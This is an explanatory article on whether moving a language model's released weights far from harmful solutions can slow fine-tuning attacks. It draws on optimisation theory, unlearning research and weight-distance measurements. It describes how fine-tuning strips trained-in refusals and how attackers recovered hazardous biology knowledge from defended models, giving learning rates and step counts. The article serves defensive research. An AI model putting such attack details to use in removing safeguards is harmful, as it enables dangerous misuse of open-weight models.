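# Weight-space distance as a defence against fine-tuning attacks

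## Fine-tuning attacks and the idea of starting the attacker far away

Fine-tuning is the further training of an already trained neural network, usually on a small dataset and for a particular purpose. It adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its outputs. If a developer publishes the weights, anyone can fine-tune the model. Most people do so for harmless purposes, but some carry out fine-tuning attacks, in which they remove the refusals that the developer trained in or teach the model a harmful task. Weight-space distance is one proposed defence. Before release, the developer moves the weights far from any values at which the model does the harmful task well, hoping that an attacker will then need much more training to reach them.

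The proposal rests on a geometric picture of training. A model with a billion weights corresponds to a single point in a space of a billion dimensions, its weight space. A loss function gives each point a number that measures how badly the model does on some chosen data. For a language model the loss is the average error in predicting the desired text, so a low loss on a collection of harmful answers means that the model readily produces such answers. Gradient descent lowers the loss in small steps. At each step the computer works out the gradient, the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and moves the weights a little way in the opposite direction:

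θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − η∇L(θₜ)

Here θₜ stands for the weights after t steps, ∇L for the gradient of the loss, and η for the learning rate, which scales each step.

A model with two weights, w₁ and w₂, can illustrate this. Let the loss on the harmful task be L = ½(w₁ − 3)². Plotted as height over the two weights, the loss forms a straight valley along the line w₁ = 3, and changing w₂ does not affect it. Suppose the attacker needs a loss of 0.005 or less, which means reaching the strip between w₁ = 2.9 and w₁ = 3.1. Starting from (0, 0) with a learning rate of 0.1, the attacker closes a tenth of the remaining gap to the valley floor with each step and enters the strip at step 33. With a learning rate of 0.5, each step halves the gap, and the attacker enters the strip at step 5.

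### What the attacker controls

*A Few Steps Further* (Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues, 2026) describes a defender who acts once, before release, and an attacker who then chooses everything else: the data, the objective, the optimiser (the rule that turns gradients into weight changes), the learning-rate schedule and the number of updates. The attacker wants a model that complies with harmful requests and is still competent, so a defence can also succeed by making harmful training destroy the model's fluency along with its refusals.

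Such attacks need little data or money, and people do this kind of training openly. For *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* (2024), Domenic Rosati and his co-authors searched Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing models, in February 2024. They found 267 language models under the keyword "uncensored", 43 under "toxic" and 21 under "evil". Many were for fiction or role-play, and they found none explicitly built for fraud or other crime. The paper also surveys earlier demonstrations. One used only 100 question-and-answer pairs to get round the safeguards of eight models, and another cut the refusal rates of Meta's Llama 2 models to close to zero for less than $200.

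The usual threat model excludes attackers with the resources to train a comparable model from scratch, since no change to the released weights would hinder them. *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (Rosati, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) also excludes attackers with the resources for distillation, which is training a new model to imitate an existing one. The paper separates two settings that call for different standards of proof. In the first, nobody is trying to defeat the defence, and slowing harmful training is still useful against accidental misuse. In the second, a motivated attacker may know how the defence works and adapt to it.

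Leaving out training from scratch also sets an upper limit on what a defence can achieve. Henderson, Mitchell and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Destructing Models*, proposed releasing models so hard to adapt to a harmful task that an adversary would rather start from random weights. They distinguished the data needed for adaptation from the compute needed. To measure the difficulty in compute, they fixed a level of harmful performance and calculated how much more compute it takes to reach that level from random weights than from the released ones. If the difference is zero or negative, the released model gives the attacker no head start.

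Henderson and colleagues' own experiment addressed only how much data an attacker needs. They trained the starting weights of a very small language model against simulated attacks, to make it hard to fine-tune the model to identify a person's gender from a biography. After fine-tuning, the model did about as well on that task as a randomly initialised one. They explained the intuition with a drawing of two starting points in a loss landscape. Gradient descent easily reaches the harmful solution from one point but is likely to get stuck on the way from the other. The difference comes from the shape of the landscape between the start and the solution, not the distance between them.

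### Four conditions for a defence

*Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* sets out four conditions for judging any defence of this kind. The defender first picks a measure of harmfulness and a threshold φ, the most harm they will accept.

The first condition is resistance, which can be strong or weak. Under strong resistance, harmful training never takes the model past φ, however long it runs. Under weak resistance, the attacker gets past φ, but only after some minimum number of training steps, which the defender tries to raise above the attacker's budget. The distance proposal is meant to provide weak resistance, since the attacker can still reach a harmful optimum that is far away.

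Stability, the second condition, requires the defended model to perform about as well as the undefended one on harmless tasks. Without it, a developer could solve the problem trivially by publishing random weights. Stability matters a great deal for defences based on distance, because large moves in weight space are easy to make and most of them ruin the model.

Generalisation is needed because the defender will not have the attacker's data. A defence built with one set of harmful examples has to hold against others, at least from the same domain (different toxic texts, say) and ideally from other domains. The last condition, trainability, is optional. A defence meets it if the defended model learns harmless tasks in about as many steps as the undefended one. A defence without trainability would still protect against attacks, but honest users would have a reason to undo it.

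Resistance to a fine-tuning attack is measured by the recovery time, which is the number of training steps the attacker needs to reach a stated level of harmful performance. With the model and batch size fixed, each step takes roughly the same amount of computation, so the number of steps can be converted into time and money. Optimisation theory also uses the number of steps as a measure.

A recovery time is hard to interpret without the attack's settings, especially the learning rate. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024) introduced TAR, a training method meant to make safeguards survive thousands of steps of fine-tuning. Rosati, Zeng and colleagues later attacked a TAR model and tracked its accuracy on a test of hazardous biological knowledge. With a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, accuracy rose only from 0.290 to 0.307 after 510 steps. With a learning rate of 10⁻⁵, it reached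 about 0.64 in about 66 steps. Since the attacker chooses the learning rate, a defence should be judged by its shortest recovery time across all the settings an attacker might reasonably try.

The size of the delay matters too. Zloczower and colleagues cite a rule of thumb from research on adversarial attacks that almost any realistic attacker who can run 100 iterations can also run 1,000. A defence that only doubles the recovery time therefore gives very little protection. They applied six defences to four open-weight models and attacked each at three learning rates, for three passes through the harmful data. All 72 defended runs ended with a more harmful model than the one released. However, one defence kept harmfulness low throughout on one of the models, and in several runs the model lost capability as it became more harmful. Overall, the defences still performed poorly, and their designers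 had mostly tested them against a fixed amount of training.

### The proposal, and three distances

Rosati, Zeng and colleagues treat training-time safety as the problem of making harmful fine-tuning take more steps, and consider several ways to do so with a single intervention before release. One is to maximise the distance between the attacker's starting weights and the solution the attacker wants. This is attractive because the distance appears in the standard formulas that bound how long gradient descent takes. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (Nguyen, Le and colleagues, 2026) begins its analysis with one of these formulas. Rosati, Zeng and colleagues see little promise in maximising distance, arguing that pre-trained weights already lie close to the solutions of most tasks and that attempts to drive them away have failed.

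On the two-weight map, the proposal works up to a point. Suppose the original model is at (0, 0) and the defender moves it west to (−10, 0) before release. The move increases the distance to the nearest edge of the harmful strip from 2.9 to 12.9. With a learning rate of 0.1, the attacker then needs 47 steps instead of 33.

Discussions of weight-space distance tend to confuse three different quantities. All three are L2 (straight-line) distances, meaning the square root of the sum of the squared differences in each weight.

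| Quantity | Measured from | Measured to |
|---|---|---|
| Distance to the harmful optimum | The released weights | The nearest weights that do the harmful task well enough |
| Displacement from the original model | The original pre-trained weights | The released weights |
| Distance travelled | The weights before a fine-tuning run | The weights after it |

The proposal concerns the distance to the harmful optimum, but the defender can directly measure only displacement, because the original weights are on disk and the nearest harmful optimum is unknown. A large displacement can leave the distance to the harmful optimum unchanged, or even reduce it. Suppose the defender moves the model north on the map, from (0, 0) to (0, 10). The displacement is 10, the same as for the move west, but the harmful valley also runs north, so the strip is still 2.9 away and the attacker still needs 33 steps.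 If the defender drifts slightly east and ends at (2, 10), the displacement rises to about 10.2, while the distance to the harmful optimum falls to 0.9 and the recovery time to 22 steps.

By the triangle inequality, moving the weights by 10 can increase their distance from the harmful optimum by at most 10. A defender who wants to add a given distance must therefore move the weights at least that far, but doing so doesn't guarantee any increase. In *Distance Is Not Enough*, Chen, Hsieh and colleagues (2026) make a related criticism of displacement as a predictor of robustness. Displacement measures how far the weights have moved but not which weights moved, so random or destructive changes score well.

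The net distance that the weights move in a successful attack is an upper bound on their initial distance from the nearest harmful optimum, because the attack by definition ends at a harmful optimum. This bound may be loose, since training does not always lead to the nearest solution.

The defender also cannot use the gradient on harmful data to judge how far the model is from a harmful optimum. Nguyen and colleagues point out that the gradient may be small because the model is on a plateau a long way from one.

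### Why the harmful optimum is a set

An attacker's solution is a region of weight space, or many regions, rather than the single point θ* that papers on optimisation usually use. Rosati, Wehner and colleagues (2024), in *Representation Noising*, count an attack as successful once the model's harmfulness exceeds the defender's threshold, so any weights past the threshold will do, even if they don't reach the lowest possible loss. On the map, this turned a line into a strip. In a real model, different harmful datasets and random seeds lead to different end points, all good enough for the attacker. Some changes to the weights also leave the model's outputs exactly the same, so each harmful model has many equivalents elsewhere in weight space.

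This makes the defender's task harder than the phrase "far from the harmful optimum" suggests. A defender can fine-tune a copy of the model on harmful data and then push the released weights away from where the copy ends up. This increases the distance to one member of the set, but it may leave the distance to the nearest member unchanged, or reduce it, as the drift to (2, 10) did.

### Unlearning and relearning

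Much of the evidence on distance comes from the neighbouring field of unlearning. Unlearning means training a model to lose a capability or the influence of particular data while keeping the rest of what it can do. Researchers call the material to be lost the forget set and the material to be kept the retain set. Relearning is later fine-tuning that brings the lost material back. In Chen and colleagues' definition, the attacker may train on data from the forget set, the retain set or both.

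Surprisingly, fine-tuning on the retain set can be enough to reverse unlearning, even though that set contains nothing the model was supposed to forget. Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues (2025) studied this effect in image classifiers in *From Dormant to Deleted*. After unlearning, accuracy on the forgotten examples was around 50%, and fine-tuning on the retain set alone brought it back to nearly 100%. The unlearning had evidently left most of the information in the weights.

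Relearning is the same process as a fine-tuning attack that restores a suppressed capability, and researchers measure resistance to both in similar ways. *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay* (2026), for instance, scores image classifiers on their resistance to relearning with a measure called "relearning convergence delay". The forgotten material in such experiments is often harmless (a class of photographs, or facts about invented authors), which makes them easier to run and publish than experiments with dangerous knowledge. Results from a classifier that recovers a few photographs may not hold for a language model that recovers a working knowledge of pathogens.

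After unlearning, the distance to the harmful optimum cannot exceed the displacement from the original model. The original model could do the task that the developer later removed, so its weights are in the set that the attacker is trying to reach. A small displacement therefore means that a solution is certainly close by, but a large one does not rule out a nearby solution, because weights other than the original may also work. This limit does not apply when an attacker wants to teach the model something it never knew, so displacement is then an even weaker guide to how far the attacker has to go.

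## What optimisation theory says about distance and training time

If a defender manages to move the released weights farther from every harmful optimum, how much longer the attacker must train depends on both the distance and the shape of the loss along the way. Rosati, Zeng and colleagues start from the classical theorems on gradient descent, which relate the number of training steps to a few properties of the loss. They identify bad local minima, weight distance and curvature as three factors a defender can manipulate.

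A local minimum is a point from which every small move raises the loss. Gradient descent stops there, so a defender could try to release the model at a local minimum where the loss on harmful data is still high. Rosati, Zeng and colleagues doubt that this can work. Research using random matrix theory suggests that such minima are rare in deep networks and may not always exist. Even if one exists, finding it is computationally intractable, and an attacker can escape it by adding random noise to the training steps.

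Curvature determines how large a step the attacker can safely take. Where the loss curves sharply, a large step overshoots the minimum, so the attacker has to lower the learning rate and take more steps. Rosati, Zeng and colleagues base their defence on this effect. They also consider making the gradients too noisy for an attacker to estimate, but earlier work showed that attackers can easily defeat this. Flattening the loss is unlikely to help either, because it lets the attacker take larger steps.

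### Two bounds on the number of steps

The theorems express curvature through a smoothness constant, L. To avoid confusion, ℓ stands for the loss from here on. A loss is L-smooth if moving the weights by any distance changes the gradient by at most L times that distance:

‖∇ℓ(x) − ∇ℓ(y)‖ ≤ L‖x − y‖

L is therefore at least as large as the largest singular value of the Hessian. Let D be the distance from the starting weights to the solution. On any smooth loss, ordinary gradient descent with a learning rate of 1/L reaches a point where the gradient is no larger than ε within

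(LD)²/ε² steps.

A better bound holds for convex losses, which have the shape of a single bowl, if the attacker uses the accelerated method of the mathematician Yurii Nesterov. His method adds momentum, so that each step continues part of the previous one, and it computes the gradient slightly ahead of the current weights. It brings the loss to within ε of its minimum in about

√(2LD²/ε) steps.

Here ε is a tolerance on the loss, not on the gradient as in the gradient-descent bound. Rosati, Zeng and colleagues leave out the most widely used optimisers, stochastic gradient descent and Adam, because their guarantees are worse than Nesterov's and still depend on L.

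At face value, both formulas support the distance proposal. Doubling D quadruples the number of steps in the gradient-descent bound and doubles it in Nesterov's. Doubling L also quadruples the gradient-descent bound, but raises Nesterov's by only about 40%. Rosati, Zeng and colleagues reject distance because they don't think a defender can make D large in practice.

Another weakness of the gradient-descent bound is that its proof uses distance only to limit how far the loss can fall. With a learning rate of 1/L, each step lowers the loss by at least ‖∇ℓ‖²/2L, so if the gradient norm stays above ε for k steps, the loss falls by at least kε²/2L. It cannot fall by more than the gap between the starting loss and the minimum loss, so k is at most 2L/ε² times that gap. Smoothness limits the gap to ½LD², which gives the looser bound in terms of distance. If a defender moves the weights a long way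 in a direction where the loss hardly rises, D grows but the tighter bound, based on the gap itself, barely changes. Writing the same model with differently scaled weights can also change D and L.

### Steps that suffice and steps that are necessary

For both results, Rosati, Zeng and colleagues prove that a certain number of training steps is enough to reach the target, but training may reach it much sooner. They print the results in the form "k ≥ …", which looks like a minimum number of steps, but the proofs don't establish the minimum that weak resistance requires.

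Nguyen and colleagues raise the same problem with a related bound for strongly convex losses, which curve upwards by at least a minimum amount in every direction. Each step multiplies the bound by 1 − 1/κ, where the condition number κ is the ratio of the Hessian's largest singular value to its smallest. In *Model Immunization from a Condition Number Perspective*, Zheng, Bai and colleagues (2025) used κ to analyse when linear models can be immunised, and designed a training method to control κ. Nguyen and colleagues found the idea compelling but called for caution, because a slowly shrinking bound does not mean that the weights converge slowly.

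The single-weight loss ℓ = ½θ² shows how far the upper bounds can exceed the number of steps actually needed. Its curvature is 1 everywhere, so L = 1. As on the two-weight map, the attacker needs a loss of 0.005 or less, which means getting within 0.1 of the minimum. From a starting point of 100, the upper bound is a million steps for gradient descent and about 2,000 for Nesterov's method. Gradient descent with a learning rate of 1/L takes one step, because on this loss it lands exactly on zero from any starting point.

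Optimisation theory does provide the kind of minimum on training steps that a defender wants. Nesterov proved that no method using only gradients can improve on his method's rate across all smooth convex losses. If the model has at least about twice as many weights as there are training steps, there is a convex loss with the given L and D on which every such method needs a number of steps proportional to D√(L/ε). In the standard construction, the weights form a chain. At the start, only the first weight has a nonzero gradient, and each step extends this to only one more weight, whichever gradient method the attacker uses.

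The theorem therefore proves that distance can make training slow, but not that it does so for a particular network, because it only establishes that a hard loss exists somewhere in the class. A language model's loss on harmful data isn't convex, and the defender has no reason to expect it to resemble the chain. Attackers can also use optimisers that estimate curvature, which the theorem doesn't cover. To use the theorem, a defender would have to show that the released model is hard to train in this particular way, and the distance D would be only one part of that argument.

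### How the slope determines the cost of distance

On the loss ℓ = ½aθ², the gradient is aθ, so it grows in proportion to the distance from the minimum. Each step of gradient descent multiplies the remaining distance by 1 − ηa. Getting from D to within 0.1 of the minimum therefore takes

ln(D/0.1) / −ln(1 − ηa) steps, rounded up.

With a = 1 and a learning rate η of 0.1, this comes to 22 steps from a distance of 1, 44 from a distance of 10 and 66 from a distance of 100. Each tenfold increase in distance adds only 22 steps, because the starting gradient is also ten times larger and so the first steps are ten times longer.

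The learning rate matters far more than distance. An attacker with a learning rate of 0.01 needs 230 steps from a distance of 1. The defender would have to put the starting point about three billion units away to make an attacker with a learning rate of 0.1 take that many steps.

Other loss shapes give very different results. If the slope is constant, every step is the same length and the number of steps grows in proportion to the distance. If the loss flattens far from the minimum, as ½ln(1 + θ²) does, the gradient shrinks with distance and the number of steps grows roughly with the square of the distance. In the table, the constant-slope loss has a slope of 1, the learning rate is 0.1, and the attacker has to get within 0.1 of the minimum.

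| Loss | Gradient far from the minimum | Steps from 1 | Steps from 10 | Steps from 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quadratic, ½θ² | Grows with distance | 22 | 44 | 66 |
| Constant slope | Stays the same | 9 | 99 | 999 |
| Levelling off, ½ln(1 + θ²) | Shrinks with distance | 28 | about 550 | about 50,000 |

These counts are simple arithmetic on invented losses, not published measurements. They show that covering the same distance of 100 can take an attacker 66 steps or 50,000. The protection in the last row comes from the flat stretch of the loss. To use this, a defender would have to find a direction in which the harmful loss levels off while the model still works on ordinary tasks. Even then, the attacker could use a large learning rate on the flat stretch and lower it near the minimum.

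### A minimum that always holds

One lower limit applies to every loss and every optimiser. The total length of the steps cannot be less than the straight-line distance they cover, so

number of steps ≥ distance ÷ length of the largest step.

*A Thermodynamic Theory of Learning Part II* (Okanohara, 2026) gives a continuous version of this limit. If training covers a distance D in time τ, the integral of its squared speed over that time is at least D²/τ. This minimum applies to any update rule.

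With plain gradient descent, the limit is weak because the steps can be very long where the loss is steep. Adam gives a more useful figure. It divides a running average of each weight's gradient by a running estimate of the gradient's usual size. As a result, each weight normally moves by no more than about the learning rate in one step, however steep the loss. If all the weights of an 8-billion-weight model move by the full learning rate of 10⁻⁵, the step has a length of

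√(8 × 10⁹) × 10⁻⁵ ≈ 0.9.

A distance of 10 therefore needs at least 12 steps, and a distance of 500 needs at least about 560. These figures, too, are calculated from Adam's update rule rather than measured in experiments. With Adam's usual settings, however, a weight whose gradient jumps after a long period near zero can briefly move about three times as far per step. If every weight did so at every step, the minimums would fall to about a third of these values.

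In practice, the attacker will usually need many more steps than this. The gradients of many weights keep changing sign from batch to batch, which makes Adam's steps shorter, and successive steps rarely point the same way.

Under Adam, the minimum number of steps an attacker needs grows in proportion to the distance, as it does on a constant slope. This gives the defender a guarantee, but only a large distance rules out long attacks. To rule out any attack shorter than 1,000 steps at a learning rate of 10⁻⁵, the released weights would have to be about 900 from the nearest harmful optimum, which is equivalent to changing each of the 8 billion weights by 0.01. An attacker who can train at 3 × 10⁻⁵ reduces the guaranteed minimum to a third, or about 333 steps.

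The same calculation can be run in reverse to give an upper limit on how far the weights moved in attacks that have already succeeded. Rosati, Zeng and colleagues used a variant of Adam to attack an 8-billion-weight Llama model after an unlearning method called ELM had removed hazardous biological knowledge. At a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, the model took 120 steps to score above 60% on a test of that knowledge. Each step could cover at most about 0.09, so the unlearned weights were within about 11 of weights that passed the test. Without ELM, the model reached that score in about 93 steps, so its starting weights were within about 8 of weights that passed.

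The recovery times also suggest that the limit on step length was not the main constraint. If it were, a tenfold increase in the learning rate should have made recovery ten times faster. For the ELM model, raising the learning rate from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ made recovery only about five times faster, cutting it from 120 steps to about 23. After the learning rate was tripled from there, recovery still took 20 steps.

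Okanohara gives an example in which distance alone doesn't predict how hard a target is to reach, even when curvature is held fixed. A learner starts at (0, 0) and can move only along the first axis. The targets (1, 0) and (0, 1) are equally far away and can have quadratic losses with identical Hessians, but the learner can reach only (1, 0). If the learner can move along both axes but responds a tenth as strongly along the first as along the second, reaching (1, 0) takes 100 times as much input energy as reaching (0, 1).

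Another of Okanohara's examples shows why training may not end at the nearest solution. Every point on the line x + z = 1 solves the task, and the nearest to the origin is (½, ½), about 0.71 away. An optimiser that scales movement along x down to a fifth ends up at (1/6, 5/6), about 0.85 away. Okanohara is writing about continual learning, in which a model learns new tasks while keeping old ones, and he does not claim that his theory predicts how real networks behave. A defender also can't count on the optimiser being restricted in this way, because the attacker chooses it.

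### The transition-probability model

Another line of theory replaces the number of steps with a probability. Achille, Mbeng and Soatto (2018), in *Dynamics and Reachability of Learning Tasks*, asked how likely stochastic gradient descent is to get from the solution of one task to the solution of another in a given time. They treated training as a particle that slides downhill while random noise jostles it. For a start at w₀ and an end at w_f, their formula is

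p = exp(−[U(w_f) − U(w₀)]/2ν) × ∫ exp(−(1/2ν) ∫ [½ẇ² + V(w)] dt) dw(t).

U is the loss plus a penalty on large weights. The noise level ν rises with the learning rate and falls with the batch size. The exponential in front of the integrals is the static factor, which depends only on the loss at the two ends. The rest is the reachability factor, which sums the contributions of all paths between those two points. Each path's contribution depends on the speed of the weights, ẇ, and on V, which combines the size of the gradient with the curvature.

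Rosati, Wehner and colleagues used a simplified version to motivate RepNoise, a defence that trains a model's internal activations on harmful text to resemble random noise. They dropped the noise terms and the curvature, leaving

p ≈ exp(−[ℓ(θ\*) − ℓ(θ₀)]) × ∫ exp(−∫ ∇ℓ(θₜ) dt) dθ(t),

where θ₀ is the released model and θ\* is the harmful optimum. The defender can change only θ₀ and wants to make p small.

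Neither factor is a distance between weights. The "static distance" in these papers is a difference in loss, and two models can be far apart in weight space with the same loss. Achille and colleagues criticise weight distances because very different weights can represent the same function. Distance still has an indirect role in their original formula, because the squared-speed term penalises moving far through weight space in a short time, much like Okanohara's budget. The RepNoise version replaces that term with the gradient, which removes the indirect role.

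The sign of the static factor is also a problem. As printed, exp(−[ℓ(θ\*) − ℓ(θ₀)]) grows when the starting loss ℓ(θ₀) grows. Gradient ascent on harmful data raises this loss, so it increases the static factor and, other things being equal, makes the attack more likely to succeed. Rosati, Wehner and colleagues conclude the opposite. They state in the main text that gradient ascent decreases both factors, but in the appendix proof they state that it increases the static term and then conclude that the transition probability falls.

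The printed sign matches the formula of Achille and colleagues, so it is not a copying error. Deriving the formula again for a process that moves down the gradient gives the same sign. Achille, Paolini and colleagues (2019) also use it in a follow-up paper, *The Information Complexity of Learning Tasks, their Structure and their Distance*, and explain that a high static term means a small distance between tasks. The sign makes physical sense too, since a ball is more likely to roll into a valley from high on the slope than to climb out of a deeper one. Reversing the sign would fix the proof, but the formula would then describe training that tends to go uphill.

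The static factor therefore gives no reason to use gradient ascent, so any protection must come from reachability. Rosati, Wehner and colleagues argue that ascent makes the gradients larger, and that paths with large gradients are less likely. In the original formula, however, a large gradient lowers the probability only if the weights fail to follow it. On the loss ½θ², moving the starting point from θ = 1 to θ = 10 increases the drop in loss to the attacker's target from about 0.5 to about 50. This makes the static factor much larger, but along the path that gradient descent follows, the reachability factor shrinks by exactly the same proportion and cancels the increase.

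The move does change the time needed to follow that path, which doubles when the starting point goes from 1 to 10, the same logarithmic increase as before. If the attacker has less time than that, noise would have to push the weights along faster than the gradient does, and the formula gives such paths a low probability. The model therefore supports gradient ascent only where it makes the descent slower.

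Achille and colleagues tested their theory on image classifiers, leaving out the reachability factor. A network took longer to fit a standard image dataset when they replaced more of its labels with random ones, in line with the theory once they had fitted its constants. They also found that fine-tuning a network from a complex task to a related simple one was generally quicker than going the other way. The straight-line distance between two trained networks is the same in both directions, so it cannot explain this difference. Fine-tuning time did track a different measure of task distance, the extra information a network has to learn for the new task.

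Achille, Paolini and colleagues give an example of what that measure misses. A set of images and a slightly blurred copy are almost the same task, yet a network trained on one can fail when fine-tuned on the other. They conclude that two tasks can be very close with no likely path between them.

The gradient argument for RepNoise has weaker support. The theorem that Rosati, Wehner and colleagues cite links higher loss to lower mutual information between a model's activations and the correct outputs. It doesn't establish that the gradients grow, and they need not grow on a plateau. In their conference slides, they concede that RepNoise does not minimise the transition probability optimally and that understanding of training dynamics is still very limited. When Rosati, Zeng and colleagues later tracked attacks on RepNoise models, the gradients were often larger than usual at the start, but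 in the runs where the defence held, they became small and the loss stopped changing.

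## Measurements of how far fine-tuning moves a pre-trained model

Rosati, Zeng and colleagues reject the distance proposal partly because they think pre-trained weights already lie close to the solutions of most tasks. Neyshabur, Sedghi and Zhang measured this distance directly for image recognition in *What is being transferred in transfer learning?* (2020). They trained copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier with about 25 million weights, on four tasks. Some copies started from random weights, and others started from weights pre-trained to classify the photographs in ImageNet, a large public collection.

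Three of the tasks used images of the same 345 kinds of object in different styles: photographs, clip art and quick hand-drawn sketches. In the fourth, CheXpert, the network had to detect five conditions in chest X-rays. Each training set had 50,000 images. The table gives the L2 distances between the resulting models, rounded to whole numbers.

| Task | Fine-tuned model to pre-trained weights | Model trained from scratch to pre-trained weights | Between two fine-tuned models | Between two models trained from scratch |
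|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 165 | 797 | 193 | 815 |
| Clip art | 157 | 812 | 178 | 822 |
| Sketches | 195 | 785 | 219 | 777 |
| Chest X-rays | 237 | 598 | 200 | 255 |

Fine-tuning moved the weights by a distance of 157 to 237, where 157 is equivalent to changing each weight by about 0.03. The models trained from scratch started from different weights and ended 598 to 812 away from the pre-trained weights, which shows that each task also has solutions much farther away than fine-tuning reaches. The fine-tuned models also learned faster and did better on all four tasks than the models trained from scratch.

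An appendix table lists how far each model moved from its own starting point. Its figures for the fine-tuned models should match the first column above, but they are 21 to 38 times larger, depending on the task. The table therefore cannot be used to determine how far the models trained from scratch moved.

### The interpolation test and the missing barrier

Two good models can be close together and still have bad models between them. To check for this, Neyshabur and colleagues took the weights of two trained models, Θ₁ and Θ₂, and tested a series of models on the straight line between them:

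Θ(λ) = (1 − λ)Θ₁ + λΘ₂, with λ going from 0 to 1.

At λ = ½, every weight is the average of the two models' weights. Averaging two good networks usually produces a bad one, and researchers call the rise in loss along the line a barrier. Two models without a barrier between them have linear mode connectivity, a property that Siddiqui and colleagues later linked to resistance to relearning. The line has to be straight because earlier research had found curved low-loss paths between almost any two solutions, so a test that allowed curves would rarely find a barrier.

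Neyshabur and colleagues found no barrier between two models fine-tuned on the same task. Some models with weights between those of the two did slightly better than either. Models trained from scratch had clear barriers between them, even when they started from identical random weights.

They describe the fine-tuned models as lying in one basin, which they define as a convex region (one that contains the straight line between any two of its points) that meets two conditions. Inside the region, the loss differs from its mean by at most ε on average. At the edge, the loss must rise by at least 2ε when the weights move outwards or receive random noise of length about δ. For photographs, with loss measured as the error rate, each pair of fine-tuned models lay in a basin with ε = 0.0038 and δ ≈ 49. The error rate averaged 21% across that basin and typically varied by less than half a percentage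 point.

The basin also extended across tasks. Accuracy rose in the middle of the line between the weights of a model fine-tuned on clip art and those of one fine-tuned on photographs. *Transferring Learning Trajectories of Neural Networks* (Chijiwa, 2023) adds a smaller piece of evidence. Chijiwa copied the weight changes from one network's fine-tuning onto a second pre-trained network and then fine-tuned the result. The second network ended in nearly the same basin as it did after ordinary fine-tuning.

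The missing barrier makes it possible to show that distance travelled overstates the distance to the nearest solution. Suppose that both clip-art models lie 157 from the pre-trained weights. They are 178 apart, so by Pythagoras the point halfway between them is

√(157² − 89²) ≈ 129

from the pre-trained weights. A model that does the task about as well is therefore nearly a fifth closer than the ones fine-tuning found. There may be others closer still. An attacker can also stop as soon as the model is harmful enough, whereas these models trained for 100 passes through the data.

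### CheXpert and the language-model exception

The chest X-ray results show that a short distance between two models does not guarantee that they are in the same basin. Two models trained from scratch had a barrier between them even though they ended only 255 apart, not much more than the 200 between two fine-tuned models. There was even a small barrier between the best and final versions from a single training run.

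Neyshabur and colleagues do not explain why CheXpert differs. The training differed too, with larger batches, a constant learning rate and up to 400 passes through the data, so the medical images may not be the cause.

Language models provide clearer exceptions. In *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022) studied copies of BERT, an early language model from Google, fine-tuned on three text-classification tasks, such as deciding whether one sentence follows from another. The copies for each task differed only in the random seed, which set the order of the data and the starting values of a small output layer. Even so, they ended in separate basins, with no barriers between copies in the same basin but large ones between copies in different basins.

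On the sentence task, one group of models relied mainly on shared words and tended to classify "the nurse called the doctor" as implying "the doctor called the nurse". The other group relied more on sentence structure. Juneja and colleagues grouped the models by the "convexity gap", the highest barrier on any stretch of the line between two models. Straight-line distance produced similar groups. In a paraphrase task, further training moved some models near the boundary into the larger group, but those near the centre of their own group became more firmly settled there.

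With several basins, a defender has more solutions to move the model away from. The barriers between the basins don't obstruct an attacker, because ordinary fine-tuning reached each one from the same pre-trained weights.

### Basins in larger language models

Chen, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Pre-training and Fine-tuning from Loss Landscape Perspective*, looked for basins in three language models with 7 to 8 billion weights. They moved the weights in random directions and measured general knowledge, mathematics, coding and safety. Each ability stayed nearly constant up to some distance and then collapsed. This distance was largest for general knowledge. The regions in which the models kept their more specialised abilities lay inside the general-knowledge region, although some were about as wide. The safety region was as wide as the general-knowledge region in Llama and Qwen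 models, but much narrower in a Mistral model.

These regions are large. Qwen2.5-7B kept a safety score of at least 0.9 out of 1 after the addition of random noise with a standard deviation of 0.003 to every weight. In a model with 7 billion weights, that noise has a total length of

√(7 × 10⁹) × 0.003 ≈ 250.

However, the direction of a weight change matters much more than its length. When Chen, Dong and colleagues searched for the most damaging direction, every ability collapsed at the smallest distance they plotted.

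Fine-tuning directions fell between these extremes. The direction from Qwen2.5-7B to its official long-context version behaved much like a random one. Fine-tuning on Alpaca, a public set of ordinary instructions, gave a narrower region. Ten steps of fine-tuning on harmful examples gave the steepest decline, and the model then began its answers with "Sure, here is" but supplied no facts. That attack removed the refusals but did not produce a competent harmful model, so it would not meet the attacker's second requirement.

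### How far large language models travel

How far fine-tuning moves a language model's weights depends heavily on the training method. Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to imitate supplied answers, while reinforcement learning has it produce its own answers and rewards the good ones. *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models* (2025) compares several methods on Qwen3-8B-Base and reports weight updates with average L2 norms from 0.01 to 21.24.

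*Sparse but Critical* (2026) reports much smaller relative weight changes from reinforcement learning than from supervised fine-tuning in both a 7-billion-weight and a 32-billion-weight Qwen model. Its measure is the total absolute change in the weights divided by the sum of their absolute sizes before and after training. Because the measure adds up absolute changes instead of squaring them, its values do not convert directly into L2 distances.

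Reinforcement learning also leaves most weights unchanged. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that between 68.5% and 96% of weights kept their values, although all of them were trainable. Supervised fine-tuning, by contrast, changed weights throughout the model. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a reasoning model, kept 86% of its weights unchanged after more than 8,000 steps of training. A long training run can therefore move a model only a short distance, so a short distance doesn't imply a short recovery time.

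In *Neural Thickets*, Gan and Isola (2026) skipped training and instead added random noise to pre-trained weights, keeping the versions that did best on a chosen task. A substantial fraction of the random changes improved performance in large models, but in small models improvements were so rare that finding them took a method like gradient descent.

*On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026) describes repeating the experiment on 18 models with GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. For each model, the search tried 300 random changes, kept the 20 best and tested them on new problems. Twelve of the models showed lasting improvements, and on average a fifth of the selected changes still helped on the new problems.

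These improvements may depend less on the geometry than they seem to. *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations* (2026) kept the weights fixed and added random noise to the scores from which the model picks each word. Choosing the best versions and letting them vote still improved performance. The result leaves open whether useful solutions are also common near the model's weights. In any case, a small improvement on a task may fall far short of what an attacker needs.

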